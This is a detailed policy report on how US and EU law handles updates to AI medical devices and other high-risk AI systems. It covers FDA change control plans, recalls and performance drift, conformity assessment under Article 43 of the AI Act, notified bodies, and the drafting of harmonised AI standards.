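| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (patients with the disease whom it identified) | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | Above 30% |
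| Specificity (patients without the disease whom it ruled out) | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | Above 80% |

The protocol also required evidence that the new version was less than 10 percentage points worse than the old one. For sensitivity, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so the update passed, although the apparent improvement could be due to chance. The margin is generous enough that an update that lowered sensitivity from 41% to 35% could pass if tested on enough patients, even though it would miss about five more of every 83 patients with the disease.

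Testing both versions on the same patients rules out differences between patients as an explanation for the result. But hospitals and trials collected these cases between 2005 and 2018, so they may be a poor guide to performance on today's scanners. There is also a risk in reusing them for later updates. If a company tries ten versions on the same patients and releases the best, part of that version's apparent advantage will be luck.

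In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how it will control the risks. One risk for Fibresolve was that doctors might not have a breathing measurement. It was missing for 29 of the 300 patients, so the company kept the first version as a fallback. Only eight of those 29 had the disease, too few to show how well the fallback works.

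Once a plan is in place, the manufacturer tests its own updates and releases them without sending the results to the FDA for approval. In a clearance letter for another device, FDA (2025) explains that a company needs a new clearance if it departs from its plan in a way that could significantly affect safety, and that selling the device without one is illegal. But the company decides whether it has kept to the plan. A dishonest manufacturer could misreport its tests, much as PIP misreported its gel, and a vague plan could lead even an honest one to misjudge whether it has complied.

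### How many devices have a plan

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026. The agency compiles it from terms in public summaries and warns that it is incomplete. Only a minority of newly authorised devices have a change plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, a study of devices authorised in 2024, found plans for 28 of 168 (16.7%), and more than half of the 28 were in radiology. IntuitionLabs put the share at 30 of 295 (10.2%) in 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, reported in *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) that 12 of 86 records from that quarter mentioned a plan. These analysts counted devices differently, so the figures do not establish a trend.

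No device on the American market is publicly known to keep retraining itself on its patients' data. Some insulin pumps adjust to the person wearing them, but by a rule the manufacturer fixed and tested beforehand. Change plans have made it easier to release a series of locked versions but have not yet brought continued learning into ordinary medical use.

### Recalls, drift and thin public evidence

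A change plan can only be as good as the tests in it, and the public evidence for AI devices is often thin. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, September 2026) summarises an analysis of 1,357 authorised devices. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, which enrol patients and then follow them over time. Researchers had evaluated only three devices by outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. The other devices may still have been tested in other ways. A tool that measures a tumour on a scan may need only a comparison with expert measurements, and the FDA sees more evidence than it publishes.

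The gaps make it hard for outsiders to judge whether a device suits their patients. Among the 168 devices from 2024, public summaries reported the sex of the test patients for 73 and their race or ethnicity for 26. A hospital might not find out that its patients differ from the test group until the device starts making mistakes.

Recalls reveal some of the failures. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 cleared devices, of which manufacturers had recalled about 40 (5.8%), mostly because of software defects. In *JAMA Health Forum*, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied 950 devices and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed many faults. A recall does not always take a device off the market, because the manufacturer may correct the software instead. Newer devices have had less time to be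 recalled, so the share eventually recalled could be higher.

Recalls are a poor measure of performance drift, a decline that can happen when patients, scanners or medical practice change while the algorithm stays the same. Someone has to notice the decline before a recall can happen, and the correct diagnosis that would reveal it may arrive months later or never. Kore and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested ways of detecting drift in chest X-rays, using the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment. Monitoring a model's overall accuracy did not reliably reveal that its inputs had changed, and how well other methods worked depended heavily on the number of images. A small hospital may therefore have too few images to detect a change that a large network would catch.

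Change plans let manufacturers repair drift quickly if they look for it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products continue to work well, but "that's not always happening".

### How Europe treats software changes

European medical device law has no general equivalent of the American plan. When a notified body has assessed the technical documentation for a particular high-risk device, the manufacturer needs that body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. For other devices that need a notified body, the manufacturer must report planned substantial changes to its quality management system or range of devices. A notified body would expect to hear, before release, about an update like Fibresolve's, which had a new network and new inputs.

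Under the Medical Device Regulation, a new or modified algorithm that alters a device's performance or safety requires a new device identifier, whereas a bug fix or security patch usually needs only a new version number. The EU's guidance on older devices, MDCG 2020-3, makes a similar distinction. Manufacturers can keep selling these devices under their old certificates during the transition to the new regulation, but only if they make no significant change to the design or intended purpose. A modified algorithm will generally count as significant. Like the AI Act's exemption for unchanged designs, this rule discourages improvements.

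Devices that keep learning in use are harder still to certify. In a 2024 questionnaire for manufacturers, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, said that assessors could not certify them unless the manufacturer kept them within the limits it had validated. A device that tunes one setting within a tested range could meet that condition, but one that can learn anything from its data is very unlikely to.

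In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, which both bring together national authorities, published MDCG 2025-6, guidance on applying medical device law and the AI Act together. The Act's high-risk requirements apply to medical devices from August 2028. Manufacturers can keep one set of technical documentation for both laws. The guidance also covers the AI Act's exemption for changes that the provider planned and had assessed in advance, but it cannot change medical device law. A planned update might therefore satisfy the AI Act and still need the notified body's approval under device law, though the proposed reform of device law would relax this for some changes.

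The European method has an independent assessor check the finished update, which the American plan leaves to the manufacturer. But this takes up scarce assessors' time and delays corrections that could help patients. For a narrow diagnostic tool with a good reference test, the American approach seems better, as long as someone outside the company occasionally checks the results. Its advantage shrinks if an update has effects that the plan's tests were not designed to find.

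### Vehicles: auditing the update process

Car makers also change software after sale, often over the air. UN Regulation 156, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024, requires manufacturers to have a software update management system. An approval authority or its technical service audits the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The manufacturer must record which software versions are in which vehicles, protect updates from tampering and inform drivers about them. If an update fails halfway, the car must return to its previous software version or to a safe state.

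The certificate does not approve the contents of future updates, so the manufacturer must work out whether each one affects a function covered by the vehicle's approval, such as braking, and go back to the authority if it does. Regulation 156 controls how a manufacturer handles every change, while the FDA approves a plan that covers a few particular changes and the tests for them. The vehicle rules would suit AI providers that update often and cannot predict what they will change next. But a manufacturer with good records would still not know that a new version brakes late for cyclists unless it had tested for that. The regulation also covers only updates that someone decides to install, not systems that change themselves.

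### Has the FDA authorised a language model?

In December 2025, the FDA cleared a diabetes app from UpDoc, a Californian company that markets it as the first FDA-cleared software with patient-facing large language models. But in the autumn of 2026, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device using generative AI, which produces text or images.

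The public record does not fully resolve the disagreement. Patients talk to UpDoc by voice or text, reporting their blood sugar, meals and symptoms, and receive instructions about their insulin. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) points out that press reports in 2024 linked the company to OpenAI's GPT-4 and to Google models. The law firm Steptoe explains in *The Weekly Inference* that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under the doctor's treatment plan. The FDA cleared UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, so the agency may not regard it as a generative AI device.

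This design greatly reduces the risk that a language model will invent an insulin dose. The model could still pass the wrong facts to the calculator. If a patient reports a blood sugar of 115 and the model records 150, the calculator will correctly apply the doctor's rule to the wrong number.

UpDoc also has a change plan, which allows the company to update default settings and insulin products, improve the interface, add languages, accept data from new sources and add dosing features, such as adjustments for meals. The software must pass all its automated tests, imported data must exactly match manual entries, and the dosing logic must stay deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. The plan does not list replacing the language model. If the model's developer withdrew it, UpDoc would have to judge whether the replacement could significantly affect safety and, if so,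 apply again.

Other products are at earlier stages. Limbic, a mental health company, offers phone therapy with an AI voice agent under an FDA pilot programme that lets companies collect evidence from real use before authorisation. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, a company release from November 2026, announced the designation for software that drafts radiology reports. The designation gives a product priority in review but does not authorise it. The FDA has cleared a tool by the company Aidoc that flags urgent scans, a much narrower output than a chatbot's. The tool uses a foundation model, a large model adaptable to many tasks.

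Europe has gone further in at least one case. In 2025, the German company Validated Medical Information announced that Prof. Valmed had received a CE mark as a class IIb device, the second-highest risk class. Prof. Valmed uses a language model to answer doctors' questions from vetted medical sources.

### Where advance approval stops working

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency stresses on its web page that the paper does not propose policy or set out what evidence the agency will expect. Comments closed on 19 October.

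The FDA acknowledges in the paper that the possible inputs and outputs may be too numerous to test. It suggests assessing competence instead, as medical boards do with doctors. A device would undergo standard tests of its knowledge and safety, and then be evaluated with real patients or clinicians. The comparison has limits. An examiner can assume that a doctor who handles difficult cases will also manage easy ones, but a language model's abilities can be much less even. Unlike a doctor, a model can also change overnight when its supplier releases a new version.

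The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to adopt it. She sees a possible role for change plans, but criticises the agency's paper for not discussing how a manufacturer should work out the results its device must achieve. Without those required results, a plan provides no basis for deciding whether an update has passed.

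Fibresolve's plan is workable because the device answers one question, and surgical tissue was available to help confirm the right answer for about 95% of the test patients. Suppose a hospital uses a chat assistant that answers 50 kinds of medical question, and its provider wants approval in advance for every new model. If the plan sets a requirement only for the average score, a new model could pass by improving on skin rashes while getting worse at recognising heart attacks. If the plan forbids a significant decline on any kind of question, chance alone will block most updates. With a 5% risk of a false alarm on each of 50 independent checks, a new model that was no worse at anything would still fail at least one check 92% of the time.

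Better statistics can reduce the false alarms, but they usually require more test questions. The provider could also set strict limits for a few dangerous subjects, such as chest pain and overdoses, and accept small declines elsewhere. This would make a plan feasible for a medical assistant with a defined purpose, if doctors could agree on the subjects and the right answers. A plan would be much harder to make for a general-purpose assistant, whose users choose the tasks and may bring it a problem nobody thought to test.

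When a device relies on an outside developer's model, the company holding the plan may not control the changes. In its paper, the FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to model updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. It also proposes voluntary files in which model developers would give the agency confidential information that device makers could rely on in their applications. Covington notes that the device maker would still have to evaluate the finished device. A file describing the old model would help little once the developer replaced that model, unless the device maker could keep using the old version while testing the new one.

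## Who checks high-risk AI under the AI Act

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the assessor of a high-risk system may be a notified body, a public authority or the provider alone, depending on what the system is for. In the US, by contrast, the FDA reviews AI medical devices itself. The European Parliament and Council rewrote part of Article 43 in 2026.

### Which procedure applies

| Type of system | Example | Who assesses it |
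|---|---|---|
| Listed use other than biometrics | Tool that ranks job applicants | Provider alone, under Annex VI |
| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards or common specifications | Software that recognises callers' emotions, once there are standards for it | Provider alone or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Any other biometric system | The same software before there are standards | Notified body, under Annex VII |
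| Biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities, if Annex VII applies | Face recognition for finding suspects | Market surveillance authority, in place of a notified body |
| AI in a product that always needs a notified body | Lift with AI that controls the doors | Notified body, under lift law and parts of Annex VII |
| AI in a product whose maker may rely on standards instead | Ride-on toy car that brakes for obstacles | Maker alone if standards cover both the toy and the AI; otherwise a notified body |
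| AI in a regulated product that is also a listed use | Medical software that detects emotions to help diagnose depression | Whoever the product law requires |
| AI in a product whose maker may always self-assess | Diagnostic software custom-made for one patient | Nobody under the AI Act, unless it is also a listed use |
| AI in machines, vehicles or aircraft | Warehouse robot | Whoever the law for that sector requires |

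For a hiring tool, Annex VI has three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the technical documentation to decide whether the tool complies, for instance whether it is accurate enough and its training data are suitable. Finally, it checks that its development process and its plan for post-market monitoring match the documentation. If all three checks succeed, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, and no outsider reads the documentation unless an authority asks for it.

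Under Annex VII, a notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation, with access to the training and test data where necessary. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the model, including its parameters. After issuing its certificates, it audits the provider periodically. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the notified body does this work on the Commission's behalf.

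Whether AI in a regulated product counts as a safety component can depend on what happens when it fails. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, even though its purpose is to save energy. They do not treat AI that only adjusts the heating schedule as a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a higher bill.

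Unlike AI that sorts a million job applications, AI that closes lift doors gets an outside assessment and repeated audits. The difference comes from product law, which already had notified bodies for lifts but had never covered recruitment.

### Checking both the system and the company

Jacobs and colleagues mapped the procedures available for every category of product under the AI Act and the product laws to which it then applied directly. They found that each of the eight modules from the 2008 Decision was available for some products, but H1, the module closest to Annex VII, was an option only for lifts and cableways.

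They argue that many of these procedures do not suit AI systems that keep learning or whose workings are opaque. A single test of such a system is inconclusive because its behaviour may change later or be impossible to predict from the test. The assessor therefore also needs to examine how the company detects and handles unexpected behaviour. Written procedures don't prove that staff follow them, so the assessor has to return while the system is in use.

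Suppose a company makes a gas boiler with AI that adjusts the burner. Under the original Act, the company could choose a type examination followed by checks on finished boilers. The notified body would check whether the boilers burned cleanly, but it would not have to ask how the company retrained the AI. If faulty sensors recorded dirty combustion as clean and the company trained new versions on those readings, each version could be worse than the last.

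The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment would have closed this gap by adding an assessment of the quality management system. But it would also have deleted the rule requiring checks on the AI's technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that, for products assessed under module H, which relies on audits of the company, an assessor could then have approved the company's procedures without examining the AI at all.

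Their article appeared on 17 July 2026. The final amendment came a week later and avoids both problems. Article 43(3) now requires assessment and continuing surveillance of the quality management system, and it keeps the checks on technical documentation. The notified body can still demand data, run tests and, if necessary, ask for the model. If the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The boiler maker can add the AI procedures to its existing quality management system instead of running a second one.

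This largely meets the demand for both kinds of check. But the notified body has to run its own tests only if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory, so it may approve an AI system it has never tried.

### The gaps that remain

Makers of some products can still avoid a notified body by following standards. Jacobs and colleagues noticed that the original Act left it unclear whether AI in such products was high-risk. On a strict reading it was not, because the law did not oblige the maker to use an outside assessor. They favoured the broader reading, which counts such AI as high-risk, because otherwise one of Article 43's rules for high-risk systems could never apply. The European Commission took the same view in its draft guidelines, and the preamble to the EU's new toy safety law supports it.

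The toy car's braking system is therefore high-risk and must meet all the Act's requirements, but its maker may be the only one to check that it does. The amended Article 43 expressly states that adding high-risk AI to a product does not oblige the maker to choose an outside assessment. Self-assessment requires the maker to follow standards for the toy, as well as standards or common specifications that cover every AI requirement, so it will not be available until these are ready. A company that uses self-assessment will presumably also avoid the new surveillance of its quality management system, because a notified body carries out that surveillance.

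Whether a product is high-risk still depends on product laws that mostly predate AI. If a product did not need an outside assessment before, adding AI does not make it high-risk, even if the AI makes it more dangerous. The amendment narrows the category a little further by excluding products that need an outside assessment only for risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The Act's high-risk rules could therefore exclude a wireless fall detector sold as a gadget rather than a medical device, even though an elderly person might depend on it.

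Jacobs and colleagues think the most urgent omission concerns custom-made medical devices. Most of these do not need assessment by a notified body, even in the highest risk class, unless they are implants. Software made for a particular patient could therefore not count as high-risk AI, even if it guides a decision that might kill that patient. Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators probably didn't intend this, but the final amendment does not change it.

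The amendment also leaves Annex VI unchanged. Annex VI has no counterpart to the surveillance in Annex VII, so for most listed uses the provider examines its own quality management system, and only once. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, must monitor the tool after sale, but nobody has to visit the company to check whether it does.

### Finding bodies that can assess AI

A notified body for lifts may know very little about neural networks, so the AI Act requires a separate designation for AI. The body applies to the notifying authority in its own country and uses the codes in Annex XIV, which the amendment added, to specify which AI systems it can assess.

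Eleven of the codes stand for product laws, such as those on lifts and toys. Three stand for kinds of biometric system: remote identification, sorting people into categories and recognising emotions. Eight describe the technology. A body that wants to assess conventional software for recognising emotions in voices would combine the codes for emotion recognition and machine learning on audio. If the software used a large language model, the body would need the code for generative AI instead of the audio code.

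That code covers all generative AI, including every system based on a general-purpose model. Another covers emerging technologies that fit no other code, "including Agentic AI" (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves). Most current agents are built on language models, so it is unclear which of the two codes applies to them. There is also a code for systems that learn from their environment. The Commission can revise the list as technology changes. None of the codes creates a new duty to hire a notified body.

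The association of accreditation bodies recommends that bodies seeking accreditation to work under Annex VII follow EN ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for organisations that certify products, because these bodies must judge technical documentation as well as company procedures. Jacobs and colleagues consider this and the related standards well suited to AI. They work for an accreditation body, so their favourable view warrants more caution than their criticism of the Act. A body can also meet a general standard of competence without an established method for testing a language model.

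Bodies already designated under product laws may assess high-risk AI in those products if an authority has checked, as part of their existing designation, that they are independent and have enough staff who understand AI. They must still apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Where product law provides for it, they can submit one application for both designations. A body that covers several product laws has to apply under the AI Act only once.

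According to the preamble, the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in January 2028, six months before the AI requirements for regulated products begin. The article itself sets a deadline for applying but does not say what happens to a body whose application is still pending. If the power lapses, such a body could not assess AI when the work becomes compulsory in August 2028. Reading the deadline as a limit only on when bodies can apply would avoid this, but an explicit rule would be safer for providers.

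Biometric systems have no such transition. From 2 December 2027, a provider launching a new biometric system will need either standards it can follow in full or a notified body designated for biometrics. If neither exists by then, the provider normally won't be able to sell the system lawfully.

It is unclear how many bodies, if any, member states have designated so far. The best-known candidate is DEKRA, a German certification group. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that the Dutch Accreditation Council accredited DEKRA in March 2026 to assess high-risk biometric systems. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* calls it the first organisation officially authorised to do this work. But this accreditation does not amount to designation, which only a notifying authority can grant.

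Many countries had no such authority by the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how governments are carrying out the Act, found that only nine of the 27 member states had appointed both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority by 17 June 2026, though the deadline was 2 August 2025. Twelve had made partial progress, including Germany and the Netherlands, where the necessary laws were still drafts. The other six had appointed neither.

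Governments have therefore probably designated few bodies, especially as the codes for describing a body's expertise became law only in July. Some governments may have caught up since June, but experience with medical devices suggests that building capacity takes years.

### The case for self-assessment

If every hiring, education and credit-scoring system needed assessment by a notified body from December 2027, many providers would probably have to wait, as medical device manufacturers did. This would delay improvements as well as new products. The original Act's preamble also justifies relying on providers' own checks "at least in an initial phase" on the grounds that professional certifiers have experience of product safety, but these systems pose different risks. For example, knowing how to assess a pressure valve does not help an engineer judge whether an exam-marking tool treats pupils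 fairly.

The other common argument is cost. The European Parliament and Council described the burden of the Act as heavier than expected but gave no figure. Much of the cost of an assessment is the same for any provider, so it weighs most on small ones. If an assessment costs €60,000, a company with 1,000 customers can recover this by charging each of them €60, but a company with 20 customers would have to charge each €3,000. The original Act let small and medium-sized companies provide their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The amendment extends this option to somewhat larger firms.

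An outside check may also achieve less than people expect. In the 13-country comparison of chain saws and vehicle lifts, self-assessed products had fewer technical faults than those with a type examination. In the Gujarat experiment, outside auditors were unreliable when the companies they audited chose and paid them.

Providers that assess their own systems must still give authorities the technical documentation on request, and breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Jacobs and colleagues warn that a CE mark does not protect a provider from product liability. That liability matters much less for a hiring tool than for a boiler that poisons somebody, because EU product liability law covers injury and damage to property or data, not the loss of a job offer.

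### The case against it

A provider that assesses its own system chooses the tests and judges the results. Suppose its hiring tool wrongly rejects 14% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women. The AI Act sets no numerical limit for such a gap, so the provider decides whether six percentage points is acceptable. After two years of development, even an honest company may be inclined to accept the result. The provider may also decide that the tool performs only a narrow task and so isn't high-risk, though it must then document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

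The good record of self-assessed machinery is weak evidence that self-assessment will work for high-risk AI, because machine failures are easier to notice. When a chain saw injures its user, the victim knows what happened and an inspector can examine the saw. A rejected job applicant usually cannot tell whether an AI hiring tool made a mistake, and the mistake may show up only in statistics on thousands of applicants, which the provider and the employers control. Market surveillance authorities could ask for those statistics, but they check few products of any kind.

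The shortage of assessors is a good reason not to require notified bodies for every listed use in 2027. But it does not justify keeping the current arrangement indefinitely, because the arrangement contributes to the shortage. Certifiers have little reason to hire specialists in recruitment or education software while no provider of such software needs their assessment. The Commission can extend Annex VII to other listed uses, but it must first consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

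Random checks would be a cheaper way to begin. If authorities had outside experts examine 5% of self-assessed systems each year, chosen at random, a provider would face about a 23% chance of at least one examination within five years. This would take far less expert capacity than full certification, and the experts would gain experience with the systems that certifiers know least. If a public fund paid them, as in Gujarat, they would also have no financial reason to favour the providers they examine.

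## Writing technical standards for AI

Harmonised standards are meant to limit the discretion of a provider that assesses its own hiring tool. They also affect whether a maker of biometric software needs a notified body. By December 2026 the Commission appeared to have cited only one standard for the AI Act, and it covers the provider's internal procedures, not how well the AI performs.

### What the Commission ordered

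CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. In 2023, a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked them to write standards by 30 April 2025 on ten subjects: risk management, data quality, logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The Commission amended the request in 2025 to match the final Act.

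CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline, partly because existing international standards were less useful than they had seemed. The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, which tells organisations how to manage AI, was unsuitable as a basis for the quality management standard because it differed from the Act in its understanding of risk and in the purpose of the management system. In ISO/IEC 42001, risk means uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, which may be commercial, whereas in the Act it means the likelihood and severity of harm.

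In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of individual standards and how the standards fitted together.

Before publication, a draft standard goes through an enquiry, in which national bodies vote on it and anyone may comment. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the logging draft, *prEN 18229-1*, lists February 2025 as the due date for the enquiry, which began 15 months late, in late May 2026. The cybersecurity draft was more than eight months late.

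### The October 2025 shortcut

The committee normally revises a draft after the enquiry, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote. Under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passes its enquiry can skip that vote. The committee then addresses comments from the enquiry only in the next version, which it starts preparing as soon as it has published the first. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the measure covers six of the most delayed drafts, and the aim was to finish them in the last quarter of 2026.

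The quality management standard, known in draft as prEN 18286, was the first to be finished, even though it went to a formal vote. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The latest overview of the other standards is in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (July 2026), but it omits the one on accuracy and robustness, which Nannini and colleagues described as a working draft early in the year.

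| Standard | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In enquiry until 20 August 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision | Enquiry finished by July 2026; another vote to come |
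| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission in July 2026; enquiry expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission in July 2026; enquiry expected in September |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Working draft in early 2026 |

The logging draft originally covered transparency and human oversight as well. By May 2026 it covered only logging, so standards on the other two subjects are probably further behind.

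The catalogue lists 30 May 2027 as the forecast publication date for the logging standard. If the Commission then takes three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, providers will have about three months to adapt before the rules for listed uses apply on 2 December 2027. The standard may come out sooner, since iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* gave a forecast of January 2027 for EN 18286, which was published six months earlier than that.

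### What the quality management standard covers

The standards expert Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that EN 18286 is meant to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. According to BSI, this system has to cover design, data management, risk management, testing, technical documentation, post-market monitoring and change management, among other activities. The standard brings these activities together in one framework for companies in any sector. Annexes to the draft compare it with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, which should help companies that already follow either.

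Article 17 requires the provider to have written procedures for managing modifications to the system. The provider must also specify the tests it will run before, during and after development, and how often. Suppose a company builds a hiring tool on a rented language model. Its procedure might name the person who watches for new versions of the model, the tests the tool must pass before the company switches to one, and the manager who decides whether the switch requires a new conformity assessment. An auditor could then check whether the records of the last five switches match the procedure.

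None of this limits how many qualified applicants the tool may wrongly reject. A company could follow orderly procedures every time and still set itself a low pass mark.

By contrast, EN ISO 15197, the standard for home blood glucose meters, requires at least 95% of a meter's readings to fall within 15% of the laboratory value, or within 15 milligrams per decilitre if that value is below 100. If the laboratory value is 200, for example, a reading between 170 and 230 is acceptable. A tester can check this without knowing anything about the company, and an inaccurate meter fails even if the company's documentation is good.

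The European Commission reviews AI standards against a checklist. Tests should be reproducible, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements should concern the product instead of the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 could hardly meet the last criterion, because it covers Article 17, which is about the company. The standards on accuracy and bias will be a better test of whether the Commission can hold AI standards to its checklist.

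Until the other standards are ready, a provider that follows EN 18286 gains no presumption that its system is accurate or fair. A biometrics company also cannot use EN 18286 alone to avoid assessment by a notified body, because the standard covers only one of the relevant subjects.

### Private committees and public rights

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, that standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would do much of the real rule-making. Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, also legal scholars, have since objected that product-safety methods are poorly suited to protecting these rights, because how far a system may interfere with them is not a technical question.

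A hiring tool that wrongly rejects qualified women at a higher rate than qualified men illustrates the objection. Engineers can measure the gap, but an unelected committee that set the maximum at five percentage points would be deciding how much unequal treatment the law tolerates.

Critics also doubt that the committee is balanced. A large technology company can afford years of meetings more easily than a charity can. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group said that large technology companies were overrepresented in JTC 21 and that the public could not find out who the experts worked for.

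The European Commission said in a February 2026 reply that more than half of the committee's experts were from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent. The figure comes from a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group sent out. The Commission also said that it held no official statistics on affiliations, and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission therefore has no good way to check the figure, which could include consultants to technology companies who might reasonably describe themselves as independent.

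The Commission also defended industry's involvement, saying that companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. This is a good reason to include them, but not to keep their names from the public.

Other interests have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286 and is writing the risk management standard. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, but this money covers their standards work in every field. Only the national standards bodies can vote on a draft.

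### What the courts have decided

The main ruling on the legal status of harmonised standards is case C-613/14, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2016. James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, had sued its supplier after pyrite in crushed rock made a building in Dublin swell and crack. The court ruled that the harmonised standard for such material formed part of EU law, so the court could interpret it. The judges relied partly on the Commission's supervision of the drafting, which they expected to be detailed.

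A national court that is unsure what EN 18286 means can therefore refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, so a public court rather than a private body makes the final decision on interpretation. This can happen only if someone has a dispute worth taking to court.

The Commission accepts that it must monitor the work closely. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and the Commission reviews each standard before citing it. Governments and the European Parliament can object afterwards, as they can with machinery standards. The Commission can refuse a standard that protects people too little but cannot rewrite it, and it says it may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements.

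The second important ruling, *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), is about access to standards. Two non-profits had asked the Commission for harmonised standards on toy safety, and it refused because of copyright. Euronews (2024) reported that in March 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission now accepts that it must disclose standards that are part of EU law, which since October should include EN 18286.

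In the Commission's view, the ruling does not extend to drafts or minutes, because these have no legal effect, and releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. But in an April 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

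The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record (European Ombudsman, 2026). But she still asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent, a request announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

The Commission also answers the charge of secrecy by saying that anybody can comment on a draft during the enquiry. The October 2025 shortcut undermines this answer. If a draft skips the formal vote, a charity that spots a serious flaw can get it fixed only in the next version, and providers may meanwhile gain the presumption of conformity by following the flawed one.

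### Common specifications as a fallback

The AI Act of 2024 allowed the Commission to write common specifications itself if CEN and CENELEC delivered late or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. A provider that follows these specifications gains the same presumption of conformity as one that follows harmonised standards. National governments vote on the specifications in a committee, which makes it clearer who is politically responsible for the result.

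In February 2026 the European Commission had no plans to adopt common specifications, although the original deadline for the standards had passed. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and said it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance is quicker to write but gives no presumption of conformity. Common specifications, like the standards, could be slow to write, because the Commission would need many of the same experts and face the same technical questions. They may be most useful as a threat, or for the few decisions that a private committee should not make.

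### Can a standard set a pass mark for open-ended AI?

The limit for glucose meters works because the meter measures one quantity, a laboratory can establish the right answer, and doctors know roughly how large an error is dangerous. Face matching nearly meets these criteria, so a standard could cap the rate of false matches under specified test conditions. Setting a limit for hiring tools is harder because recruiters disagree about who is qualified.

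A chat assistant has no fixed set of tasks. A committee could choose 1,000 tasks and require a score of 90%, but the score would depend on which tasks the committee chose, and developers could train their models on similar ones.

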